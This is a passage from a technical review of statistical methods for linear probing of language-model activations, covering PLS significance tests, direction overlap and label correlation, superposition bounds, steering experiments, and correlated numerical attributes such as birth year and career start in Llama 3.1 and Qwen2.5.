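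The fast test fails on concentrated data. If the activations vary along only one direction, PLS can return only that direction, and the training half determines only its sign. The held-out correlation is positive when the direction's correlation with the labels has the same sign in both halves, and negative when the signs differ. If the labels have almost no correlation with the direction overall, a positive correlation in one half implies a negative one in the other, so nearly every split gives a negative result. The results of all 50 splits then depend on one number, the correlation in the full sample, so the distribution of t has a different shape from the one the test assumes.

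### Error rates, power and cost

To measure false positives, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki generated labels without any signal, up to 5,000 times per dataset. The table gives the percentage of positive results for levels meant to give 5% and 10%:

| Data | Examples | Stable rank | Fast test, 5% / 10% | Permutation test, 5% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 40 | 17.1 | 3.5 / 8.5 | 4.2 / 10.0 |
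| Independent columns | 40 | 22.0 | 3.8 / 8.3 | 4.8 / 9.6 |
| Independent columns | 10 | 7.1 | 0.4 / 2.0 | 5.6 / 10.8 |
| One dominant direction | 40 | 1.10 | 4.1 / 6.1 | 5.0 / 10.0 |
| Gasoline spectra | 60 | 1.39 | 4.9 / 7.7 | 5.0 / 9.8 |
| Tecator spectra | 40 | 1.01 | 5.5 / 8.0 | 5.2 / 9.4 |

The permutation test stays close to the intended false-positive rates throughout. When data doesn't meet the rule for using the fast test, that test is mostly too conservative at these levels, which reduces power but doesn't add false positives. But at the 1% level, it gave up to 1.9% false positives on data with one dominant direction. It also gave somewhat too many on one dataset that met the rule, so the permutation test is the safer choice at stricter levels.

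They compared the fast test's power with that of the usual permutation test, which shuffles the labels and repeats a full cross-validation each time. With 40 English words and an artificial signal that explained 40% of the label's variance, the fast test detected the signal in 96.5% of samples and the usual test in 81.5%. With 500 words and a signal that explained 5%, both detected it about 95% of the time. These signals apparently lay along the direction of greatest variance, where PLS is most likely to find them.

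The tests did less well on real labels with added noise. In samples of 40 words, the new permutation test detected valence 46% of the time, the fast test 41% and the usual test 34%. In samples of 40 Tecator spectra, the new permutation test detected the fat content of meat 54% of the time with PLS, but 99.5% of the time with a ridge probe. This is probably because the first PLS component of these spectra lies almost entirely along the dominant direction, while much of the information about fat lies in other directions. A concept may therefore be present even if the first component fails the test, so a failure is only weak evidence that it is absent.

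Speed is a clearer advantage. On all 13,365 words, the fast test took 3 seconds, the new permutation test 24 seconds and the usual permutation test 388 seconds. The new permutation test is fast because the held-out scores of one-component PLS are a linear function of the training labels, so it can process all the label shuffles at once without refitting the model. With 200 examples and 20,000 columns, the new test takes only 15% longer than the fast test.

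### A significant component that matches no concept

A component can pass these tests without corresponding to anything meaningful in the data. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki built labels from two known directions, one that raised the label and one that lowered it, whose cosine was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They fitted two components and checked whether the second component matched the second direction.

The second component didn't recover the second direction that the experimenters chose. The absolute cosine between the two averaged between 0.04 and 0.29, and a random direction in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. Yet the second component was correlated with the label and passed the test in 80–100% of runs. A single label can't identify the two chosen directions because it depends only on their weighted sum, which infinitely many other pairs share.

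PLS with two components also failed to find the missing direction when the label depended partly on the product of two positions in the data. Adding the product to the data as an extra column made the first component point largely along that column, with a cosine of 0.79.

### Rotated axes

Components are often hard to interpret, so analysts may rotate them. K components span a K-dimensional subspace, and any K perpendicular axes in that subspace also describe it. Varimax, a standard method from psychology, picks axes on which a few items have large values and most have values near zero, which makes the axes easier to name.

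Rotating the scores leaves the predictions unchanged. If T holds the scores, b holds their least squares coefficients, and Q is a rotation, then the rotated scores TQ have coefficients Qᵀb, and the predictions are TQQᵀb = Tb. Any test based on held-out predictions from the whole subspace therefore gives the same p-value after rotation.

But the p-values of the original components do not apply to the individual rotated axes. Suppose the first component predicts the label, the second is pure noise, and their scores have equal variance. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new axes, (t₁ + t₂)/√2 and (t₁ − t₂)/√2, and each correlates with the label 0.71 times as strongly as the first component. Both would look significant, although only one direction carries any signal. We can conclude only that a rotated axis belongs to a subspace that predicts the label.

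Lenartowicz and Plisiecki rotated three components for each of eight sets of ratings in English, Polish and Spanish. The first axis for English valence runs from words like "violations" and "injuries" to "elegant" and "lovely". The third runs from "industrial", "containing" and "storage" to "blessings", "sincere" and "compassion". Lenartowicz and Plisiecki interpret the third as a correction, because the first component predicts too high a valence for emotional words and too low a valence for technical ones.

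They checked this interpretation in several ways. In both English and Polish, the third axis for arousal had almost entirely different top words from the third axis for dominance, so the axis depends on the label as well as on the word vectors. Replacing the word vectors with random vectors gave incoherent lists. Still, the interpretation rests on reading lists of 20 words, and it did not hold for every embedding. With vectors from the language model XLM-R, the second and third axes reflected topics such as food, and the difference between abstract evaluations and concrete nouns. The entries of an activation have no names, so varimax has no readable entries to align the axes with.

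### Not yet run on probes of deep networks

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki did not run their tests on linear probes of deep-network activations. In their closest experiment, they averaged each word's XLM-R vectors over up to 20 sentences, removed the dominant direction and planted an artificial signal. The fast test detected this signal about as often as in GloVe. They also applied the tests to a ridge probe, but only on GloVe vectors and Tecator spectra. The permutation test had the right error rate there, but the fast test was too conservative. On 200 words, it gave positive results 1.6% of the time instead of 5%, because its correction is suited to one-component PLS.

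The permutation test's guarantee does not depend on where the vectors come from, so it should hold for activations if the examples are independent. Its power on activations with one dominant direction is unknown, and the result for fat in meat suggests it could be low with a single PLS component.

A positive result also says nothing about which concept the probe reads, so a birth-year probe that relied on career starts would still pass.

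### A threshold below which the signal disappears

These tests control false positives, but no test can recover a signal that the sample barely contains. Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, calculated this limit on recovery for a related form of PLS. This form replaces the single label with a second matrix Y that has many columns, such as a second set of measurements on the same patients. It finds pairs of directions, one in each matrix, whose scores covary most. These directions are the singular vectors of XᵀY.

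In their model, each matrix is a sum of signals that both matrices share, signals that only one of them has, and independent noise. The numbers of samples and columns all grow in fixed proportion. The threshold τ is the largest solution of a cubic equation. If both matrices have the same number of columns and β is the number of samples per column, the equation gives

τ = (β + √(β² + 8β))/2

Suppose the two matrices share only one signal, with identical scores in both, and its variance is v times the variance of the noise along any one direction. The condition for detecting it then becomes (1 + βv)² − 1 > τ. With 1,000 samples, v must exceed 0.26 if each matrix has 100 columns, 0.73 if each has 1,000, and 1.6 if each has 5,000. Below the threshold, the signal's singular value can't be distinguished from those of the noise, and the directions that PLS returns become orthogonal to the true one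 as the matrices grow.

A signal above the threshold is detectable, but PLS recovers its direction only approximately. With 1,000 samples, 1,000 columns and v = 2, the cosine between the recovered and true directions is 0.75. Léger and Chatelain also describe three ways in which the components can mislead:

- A strong signal in only one matrix can produce a component, although the other matrix contains nothing related to it. In a simulation with no shared signal at all, four such components stood out from the noise.
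- A shared signal whose scores are only partly correlated between the matrices can produce two components. In another simulation, two shared signals produced three.
- When there are several shared signals, each recovered direction is generally a mixture of the true ones. The mixing disappears only in special cases or as the signals become infinitely strong.

They explicitly exclude PLS with a single label, so these thresholds don't apply to an ordinary probe. With one label, the first weight vector degrades gradually. Its signal is the true vector of covariances between the activation and the label. For a label with variance 1, chance covariances add a noise vector of length about √(V/n), where V is the total variance of the activation and n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and 5,000 independent directions of variance 1, this noise has length 2.2. If the label matches one of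 the directions perfectly, the weight vector has a cosine of only 0.41 with that direction. If the label's correlation with the direction is 0.3, the cosine is 0.13. *A non-asymptotic analysis of the single component PLS regression* (2023) similarly finds that the method's performance depends on the ratio of the first component's signal to the noise.

### Does PLS converge when the dimensions grow too?

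A method is consistent if its estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether PLS is consistent when the number of columns also grows. In 2010, Chun and Keleş published the negative result that Lu and colleagues cite. *Cross validating extensions of kernel, sparse or regular partial least squares regression* (2018) attributes the inconsistency to a large number of irrelevant columns. *Regularized Partial Least Squares with an Application to NMR Spectroscopy* (2012) credits Nadler and Coifman with a similar finding in 2005.

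Cook and Forzani later studied predictions instead of coefficients. Léger and Chatelain say this line of work established rates at which PLS predictions converge in various high-dimensional settings.

The two results are compatible because the answer depends on how many columns carry information. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 5,000 columns of variance 1, and ten of the columns have a covariance of 0.3 with the label. The signal then has length 0.3 × √10 = 0.95 and the noise again has length 2.2, so the first weight vector has a cosine of 0.39 with the true one. Doubling both the examples and the irrelevant columns leaves the cosine unchanged. If all 5,000 columns had a covariance of 0.3 with the label, the signal would have length 21 and the cosine would be 0.99. Adding more such columns would lengthen the signal and the noise by the same factor.

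The number of components also matters. *Kernel Partial Least Squares is Universally Consistent* points out that Chun and Keleş assumed a known number of relevant components and ran PLS for at least that many steps. It proves that the predictions of a kernel version of PLS do converge, even in infinitely many dimensions, if a suitable data-based rule stops the method early. This is more reassuring for someone who wants predictions than for someone who wants the direction.

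Chun and Keleş proposed sparse PLS as a remedy. For a single label, it shrinks every entry of the first weight vector towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any entry that would cross zero to zero. In the example with ten relevant columns, chance covariances are typically about 0.03, so a cut-off of 0.1 would remove all but about eight of the 4,990 irrelevant columns and keep the ten relevant ones. *New developments in Sparse PLS regression* (2016) likewise concludes that PLS needs some form of column selection to be consistent in this setting.

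Sparse PLS helps only if the concept occupies few columns. In the valence data, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki limited each of three components to a fixed number of the 300 columns. The R² on the fitted words was 0.575 with 25 columns per component, 0.621 with 100 and 0.631 with all 300. Valence can therefore be read from a minority of the columns, but many of the others carry some information about it.

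## What overlap between concepts costs

A probe trained on a large sample can pass a significance test and still respond to the wrong concept. This happens when two concepts occur together in the samples (label correlation, ρ) or when the network encodes them along similar directions (direction overlap, c). Researchers often call both problems entanglement, but they have different causes, and more data helps with only one.

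Label correlation is a property of the samples. For example, birth year and career start are strongly correlated among people in an encyclopedia, regardless of how the network encodes the two dates. Direction overlap is the cosine between the network's encoding directions u and v, and it stays the same whichever people the researcher samples. Either can occur without the other, as the earlier two-concept example and its variant with overlapping directions showed.

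### Correlated labels leave few informative samples

Suppose a researcher knows both labels for every sample and wants to estimate the direction u along which the network encodes concept a. Entry j of the activation is

xⱼ = a·uⱼ + b·vⱼ + noise

where a and b have variance 1 and the noise has variance σ². Regressing xⱼ on a alone gives uⱼ + ρvⱼ, because b tends to rise with a. Adding b to the regression removes this bias but increases the random error.

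The error increases because only the part of a that b doesn't predict can tell the two apart. That part is a − ρb, and its variance is 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ². The error variance of a regression coefficient is the noise variance divided by n times the variance of the predictor, which here is

σ²/(n(1 − ρ²))

Label correlation multiplies the error variance by 1/(1 − ρ²), which statisticians call the variance inflation factor. At ρ = 0.8, this factor is about 2.8, so a researcher needs about 2,800 people to estimate u as precisely as with 1,000 people and uncorrelated labels.

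When two yes-or-no concepts, a and b, have a strong positive correlation ρ, few samples have one without the other. Suppose each concept is present in half the samples, and its label is 1 when present and −1 when absent. The product of the two labels is 1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, and ρ is the average product. If they disagree in a share q of the samples, ρ = 1 − 2q, so q = (1 − ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.8 and 100 samples, 45 have both concepts, 45 have neither, five have only a and five have only b.

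To measure the effect of a with b held fixed, we can compare the 45 samples that have both concepts with the five that have only b. The variance of the difference between the two means is σ²(1/45 + 1/5) = 0.22σ². If the labels were uncorrelated, each group would have 25 samples and the variance would be 0.08σ², so the correlation again increases the variance by a factor of 2.8.

| Label correlation ρ | Samples in 100 where balanced labels disagree | Variance inflation 1/(1 − ρ²) |
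|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 10.3 |

In thousands of dimensions, these errors add up. With 1,000 samples, uncorrelated labels, and noise with a variance of 0.04 in each of 5,000 directions, the errors in the estimate of u form a vector with a squared length of 5,000 × 0.04/1,000 = 0.2. Since u has length 1, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.91 with the true direction. The cosine falls to 0.80 at ρ = 0.8 and to 0.57 at ρ = 0.95.

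Better sampling can fix this. If the researcher picks 25 samples with each of the four combinations of labels, ρ is zero in the sample even if it is 0.8 in the population. At that correlation, the researcher would have to label about 500 samples to find the 50 in which the labels disagree. Some combinations may not exist, such as a career that starts before the person's birth, so the researcher can only look for people who started unusually early or late.

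### Overlapping directions amplify noise

Now suppose that the researcher knows u and v exactly and wants to read a from a new activation x = a·u + b·v + noise. A vector w that responds to a and ignores b has to satisfy w·u = 1 and w·v = 0. Many vectors do. The shortest is a combination of u and v, since any part at right angles to both would add length without helping. Writing it as αu + βv turns the two conditions into α + βc = 1 and αc + β = 0, which give

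w = (u − cv)/(1 − c²)

Its squared length is (1 − 2c² + c²)/(1 − c²)² = 1/(1 − c²). If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the reading's noise variance is σ²/(1 − c²). This is the same factor as for label correlation, with c in place of ρ. An overlap of 0.3 adds 10% to the noise variance, and one of 0.95 makes it about ten times as large.

The formulas match because the geometry is the same. Subtracting a unit vector's projection onto another unit vector leaves a vector whose squared length is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between them. For label correlation, the vectors are the two lists of n labels, centred and rescaled to unit length, and their cosine is ρ. For direction overlap, the vectors are u and v, which have d coefficients each.

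More samples remove only the error caused by label correlation. They would help us estimate u and v, but the calculation already assumes we know both. The remaining noise is in the activation we want to read, so it would affect even a probe trained on unlimited data. Reading the concept at another layer, where the directions overlap less, might help.

Removing the overlap isn't always worth the extra noise. Reading along u gives a + cb plus noise, so if a and b are uncorrelated, the error variance is c² + σ². Reading along the vector that ignores b gives an error variance of σ²/(1 − c²), which is smaller only when σ² is below 1 − c². At c = 0.6, reading along u is more accurate once the noise variance exceeds 0.64, although the reading still contains some of b.

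When both kinds of overlap are present, they compound. With many samples, the first PLS weight vector for a is proportional to u + ρv. Its scores change by 1 + ρc when a rises by one, and by ρ + c when b does, so the response to b relative to a is

(ρ + c)/(1 + ρc)

With ρ = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the ratio is 0.95, and the probe barely distinguishes the two concepts. When both are 0.3, the ratio is still 0.55. If ρ and c have equal size and opposite signs, they cancel, and the probe does not respond to b.

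### The best reading direction differs from the encoding direction

When there is little noise, (u − cv)/(1 − c²) is a better vector than u for reading a, but the network encodes a along u. Neuroscientists have long dealt with this difference. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates to decide where to remove tissue. The weights of a decoder, which predicts a mental state from brain signals, can be large where the signal is unrelated to that state. The paper calls decoders backward models because they try to reverse the process that generated the data. Forward models predict the signals from the mental state, and their coefficients are large only where the signal is related to it.

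The brain-imaging paper *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses two hypothetical connections between brain regions to illustrate the problem. FC1 equals a behaviour Y minus some noise, and FC2 equals that noise. Their sum predicts Y perfectly, so both get a weight of 1, even though FC2 is unrelated to Y and has zero covariance with the prediction.

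The Haufe transformation uses the covariance of the activations to turn decoder weights into an encoding pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses it because decoders can put weight on brain areas with no relevant signal to cancel correlated noise. For a linear probe with weights w, the pattern is Σw, up to scale, where Σ is the covariance matrix. If concepts a and b, with encoding directions u and v, are uncorrelated and there is no noise, then Σ = uuᵀ + vvᵀ. Multiplying Σ by the vector that responds only to a gives u.

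Label correlation adds ρ(uvᵀ + vuᵀ) to Σ, and the same calculation then gives u + ρv instead. For any probe fitted by least squares, Σw equals Xᵀy/n, which is the first PLS weight vector before rescaling. The Haufe transformation therefore undoes the correction for direction overlap, as intended, but it also undoes the correction for label correlation.

For yes-or-no labels, that weight vector points along the difference of means, so the transformation turns the discriminant direction back into the difference of means.

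#### A test on three language models

The earlier example with overlapping directions favoured the discriminant direction for reading a concept and the difference of means for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They computed the directions

(S + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

for 13 values of λ, where S is again the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, while a very large one gives the difference of means. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within the classes.

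Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness, using true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and for sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on held-out texts. To score it for steering, they added it to the model's activations and measured the change in the model's preference for true answers or positive words. Stronger steering has larger effects, both intended and unintended, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

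In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading differed from the best direction for steering. Reading worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the difference of means. Repeating the comparison at ten depths gave the same order in 59 of 60 cases.

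The size of the difference depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between them had a 27–56% larger effect. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. A simple model, which assumes that only the part of the push along the difference of means matters, correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases.

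These results support the distinction between reading and encoding directions, but they don't show that the difference of means changes only the intended concept. The control for side effects used unrelated sentences. If the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be more cautious, the difference of means contains caution as well as truth, and pushing activations along it would change both.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models with linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while steering with a transferred difference of means had 44–93% of the effect of steering with the target's own. Probes may transfer better because many directions can read a concept about equally well, so small errors in the map harm them less. Sadeghi and Becker note that the maps may account for part of the steering loss.

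### How much overlap superposition requires

Some direction overlap is unavoidable if a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition. A space with M dimensions has room for at most M directions at right angles. With N directions and N greater than M, at least one pair must overlap by at least the Welch bound:

√((N − M)/((N − 1)M))

Shi and colleagues outline the proof. Put the dot products of all pairs of unit-length directions in an N × N matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues sum to N, and at most M of them are non-zero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries, and it is at least N²/M, the value it takes when M eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Subtracting N for the diagonal leaves at least N(N − M)/M for the other N(N − 1) entries. Their average square is therefore at least (N − M)/((N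 − 1)M), and the largest square can't be below the average.

Among any three directions in a plane, at least two overlap by 0.5 or more. When the directions are 120 degrees apart, every pair overlaps by exactly 0.5. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use three such directions to represent red, green and blue. A dark red with a third of full red then has the same vector as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If at most two of the three colours are present, each vector represents only one mixture.

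In thousands of dimensions, the bound is tiny. For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.015, and adding more features can't raise it above 1/√4,096 = 0.016. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that only equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions overlaps equally apart from sign, reach the bound. But even among 40,960 random directions, the largest overlap would typically be about 0.1, and removing that overlap would add 1% to the noise variance. Crowding alone therefore need not produce large overlaps between any two concepts.

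Small overlaps with many features can still add up. Suppose 100 of the 40,960 features are active at a time, each with a value of 1 and a random direction. Reading along one feature's direction picks up interference with a standard deviation of √100/√4,096 = 0.16. This is harmless for detection, because the feature's presence raises the reading by 1, which is more than six standard deviations.

The same reader does much worse when measured by R². The feature is active in only about one input in 400, so its variance is about a tenth of the variance of the interference. Shi and colleagues give a general limit for linear readers, which implies that the average R² for N independent features with equal variance can't exceed M/N, or 10% here, however rarely the features are active.

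A nonlinear reader can do better than a linear one when features overlap. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, two features share a single dimension. One raises the activation by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, so their overlap is −1. Any linear reader that responds to one feature also responds to the other, and the best possible R² is 0.5. A reader that replaces negative values with zero recovers the positive feature except when both features are active, and its R² approaches 1 as the features become rarer. Superposition can therefore also make a linear probe fail on a feature that the network encodes.

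### Measured overlaps are larger and follow patterns

#### Related meanings

Overlaps in trained networks can be much larger than crowding requires. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) measured them in the embedding matrix of Gemma 3, which gives each token its starting vector. The paper found directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. Many pairs of directions had cosines below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions would typically have cosines of about 0.03.

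Kozlowski and colleagues compared the overlaps between directions with a survey in which people rated 301 words on the same scales. The more strongly two scales were correlated in the ratings, the more their directions overlapped, with a correlation of 0.76.

The overlaps also affected the model's answers. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to associate winter with "kind". Across all pairs of scales, these side effects grew in proportion to the cosine. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, they averaged 10 percentage points. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore a bigger problem for changing a concept than for reading it, where it adds only 10% to the noise variance.

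Some of the measured overlap may come from correlation between the labels. "Kind" is a nicer word than "cruel", so the difference between them contains niceness as well as kindness. Suppose the network encoded the two scales along perpendicular directions u and v, but the antonyms for each scale also differed on the other scale, by a fraction ρ as much. The estimated directions would be u + ρv and v + ρu, whose cosine is 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). A ρ of 0.15 would be enough to produce a measured overlap of 0.29.

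There is also reason to expect genuine overlap between related concepts. Shi and colleagues describe small trained networks in which features that often occur together get similar directions, because each then helps reconstruct the other. Such concepts would have positive ρ and positive c, the combination that makes a PLS probe confuse them most.

Removing the overlap can also remove information. Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and no two entries are correlated. Whitening reduced the correlation between the model's scales and the human ratings by about 20%. People evidently use what the scales have in common when they rate words.

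#### Rare concepts

Direction overlap may also depend on how often a concept appears in the network's training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with 4 dimensions on 12 sequences, which they treated as 12 features. They measured direction overlap by a feature's "entanglement", its largest absolute cosine with any other feature. Average entanglement was around 0.8, compared with a Welch bound of 0.43, so training didn't come close to the arrangement with the least overlap. Features from under-represented sequences overlapped more with others, and the difference shrank as Li and colleagues added data for those sequences.

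They then tested whether the same holds for toxicity in a language model. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total. Linear probes on the attention heads detected toxic text more accurately when the training data was 25% 4chan text than when it included none, but only by about one percentage point on average. Without steering, models trained on more toxic text also wrote more toxic text. With steering, however, models trained on a moderate amount of toxic text wrote less toxic text than the model trained on none.

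The Olmo experiment is weaker evidence about direction overlap than the experiment on small transformers. Li and colleagues measured probe accuracy on Olmo, and accuracy can improve because the network encodes toxicity more strongly, even if the toxicity direction overlaps with others as much as before. If a concept's frequency in the training data does affect overlap, changing the network's training data can reduce the overlap, which adding probe data cannot do.

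#### Shared words

Samples can also have similar activations because they share a word, even if the word means different things. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "bank" for a lender and for a riverside, with sentences that express the same meaning in different words. The study used 407 ambiguous words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, activations in the feed-forward blocks were more similar when sentences shared a word but not its meaning than when they shared a meaning but not the word. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning.

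They divided this gap by the full range of similarity, from unrelated words to the same word in the same sense. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the last, so the advantage of the shared word shrinks as the model processes the context. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect isn't simply inherited from the token embeddings. But the ratio was already 0.71–0.88 in the embeddings, and their own test would support that argument only if the ratio were higher in the later blocks. The GPT-2 figures fit an inherited effect that fades with depth.

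The effect is also concentrated in a small share of the dimensions: removing 20 directions, at most 1% of the total, reduced the gap by 37–51%. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure of how many unrelated concepts a neuron responds to, 6.5–10.4% of the neurons it had flagged in GPT-2 were no longer flagged. By this count, which they consider conservative, shared words explain a modest part of what researchers attribute to superposition.

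Ait Hou and Hwa measured similarity between activations, not overlap between concept directions. For a probe, a shared word is a case of label correlation. If most positive examples for finance contain "bank", the difference of means also contains the direction for that word. Adding river sentences with "bank" and finance sentences without it would reduce the problem.

#### When direction overlap does no harm

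In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested the effect of overlap between directions, using artificial activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation had 512 to 5,120 dimensions and was the sum of one target feature and 20 to 120 active background features. They varied the largest overlap between any two features from 0.04 to 0.24 and computed the difference of means from 400 pairs of positive and negative examples.

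The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two classes. Across 6,000 runs, this ratio had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the difference of means and the true direction, but −0.01 with the largest overlap. In six real language models, the ratio correlated with how well steering worked at 0.69–0.82 over 38 datasets and all layers.

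The experiment is weaker evidence about direction overlap than the −0.01 suggests. By design, the background features were equally common in both classes, and so uncorrelated with the label. Their effects therefore cancel on average, and the difference of means points along the true direction however much the features overlap. The correlation of 0.91 is also partly a result of the design, because a larger gap between the classes raises both the signal-to-noise ratio and the cosine.

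With correlated labels, the signal-to-noise ratio could be misleading. Suppose the classes also differ along a background feature orthogonal to the target, by 0.8 times as much as they differ along the target. The squared length of the difference of means would then be 64% greater. If the variance within the classes stayed the same, the signal-to-noise ratio would also rise by 64%, while the cosine between the difference of means and the target's true direction would fall from nearly 1 to about 0.78.

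## Birth year read through career start: correlated attributes in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5

Birth year and career start are even more strongly correlated than was assumed in the earlier examples. Among 8,094 people for whom Wikidata lists both dates, the Spearman correlation is 0.98. The variance inflation factor is then 25, so 1,000 people give about as much information for separating the two dates as 40 people would if the dates were uncorrelated.

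Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues tested whether PLS probes can tell correlated attributes such as birth year and career start apart in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025). Earlier, patching one property in Llama 2 had changed the model's answers about others, and they suspected that language models encode the sizes of different numbers in overlapping subspaces.

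### Testing a probe on another attribute

The experiments covered three attributes of people (birth year, death year and career start) and five of places (area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude) in Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 32B). For each attribute, a PLS probe was fitted to 1,000 entities from the corpus of Heinzerling and Inui. Every probe was then tested on 402 other people with all three dates on record and 777 other places with all five attributes.

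The test compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values, so the model's factual mistakes lower the score, unlike in the Llama 2 experiments.

The career-start probe is trained on activations for questions like "In what year did Nina Foch start working?" To test it on birth years, Takagi and colleagues applied it to activations for "In what year was Nina Foch born?" and used birth years as the labels. In a second version, the prompt contained only the name, so it did not indicate a particular attribute.

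For each probe they tried many layers and numbers of components, kept the five combinations with the highest R² on the probe's own attribute, and averaged the results. The table shows the average absolute Spearman correlation:

| Model | Own attribute, question | Other attributes, question | Own attribute, name only | Other attributes, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
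| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.19 |

Some correlation between attributes is natural. If every probe read its own attribute perfectly, the correlations in Wikidata would give an average of 0.16, counting each pair of a person's attribute and a place's attribute as zero. All four models have higher averages, even though their probes are imperfect.

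The averages vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The three dates predict one another well, but most other pairs are weakly related. Takagi and colleagues point out that some correlations are higher than the natural ones, including some among area, population and latitude. They conclude that the models exaggerate real correlations.

Naming an attribute in the question raises the probe's correlation with that attribute in every model, by 0.04 to 0.08. Takagi and colleagues take this to mean that a specific prompt mainly makes the probe more specific to its own attribute. Llama 3.1 70B is an exception, because the probe's correlation with other attributes rises more (0.09) than its correlation with its own (0.07).

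The probe trained on career starts predicts birth years better than the probe trained on birth years. Takagi and colleagues infer that the model doesn't clearly separate the two dates. But the dates have a correlation of 0.98, so only about 4% of the variance in career starts is unrelated to birth year. Fitting a probe to career starts is therefore almost the same as fitting it to slightly noisy birth years, and a small advantage could put the career-start probe ahead. One possible advantage is that everyone in the test set has a recorded career start, so the test set may resemble the career-start training set more closely than the birth-year one.

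They also picked the layers and component counts that gave the highest correlation for each pair of attributes, rather than those that best fit the probe's own attribute. This made the correlations between attributes even larger. The correlations grew with model size in Llama, whereas in Qwen the larger model mainly improved how well each probe predicted its own attribute. However, choosing the highest of many results inflates the correlations.

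### Fidelity and contamination

A career-start probe would correlate with birth years even if it read only career starts. To correct for this, Takagi and colleagues use the partial rank correlation. If p is the list of predictions and a and b are two attributes, the correlation between p and a with b held fixed is

r(p, a | b) = (r(p, a) − r(p, b)·r(a, b)) / √((1 − r(p, b)²)(1 − r(a, b)²))

where every r on the right is a Spearman correlation. The numerator subtracts the correlation that p would have with a merely because both are related to b. The denominator rescales the result to what b leaves unexplained in p and in a.

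For a probe trained on a, r(p, a | b) is its fidelity and r(p, b | a) is its contamination by b. Suppose the predictions correlate 0.80 with the probe's own attribute and 0.75 with the other, and the two attributes correlate 0.90. Then

fidelity = (0.80 − 0.75 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.75²)(1 − 0.90²)) = 0.43

contamination = (0.75 − 0.80 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.90²)) = 0.11

A small gap between the raw correlations becomes a large gap between the partial correlations, and this effect grows as the attributes become more correlated. For example, if the attributes correlate at 0.98, raw correlations of 0.80 and 0.79 give partial correlations of 0.21 (fidelity) and 0.05 (contamination).

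Takagi and colleagues computed both measures at every layer, taking fidelity from questions about the probe's own attribute and contamination from questions about the other one. These are the approximate levels for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Probe trained on | Other attribute | Fidelity | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Career start | peaks above 0.3 | below 0.2 |
| Career start | Birth year | below 0.2 | above 0.4 |
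| Population | Area | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | below 0.6 | above 0.4 |

This asymmetry is not visible in the raw correlation between the two dates' probes and labels, which rises quickly up to layer 10 and then levels off, whichever date the probe was trained on. Qwen2.5 32B shows the same pattern for the dates with less contamination, and the asymmetry also appears in the other two models.

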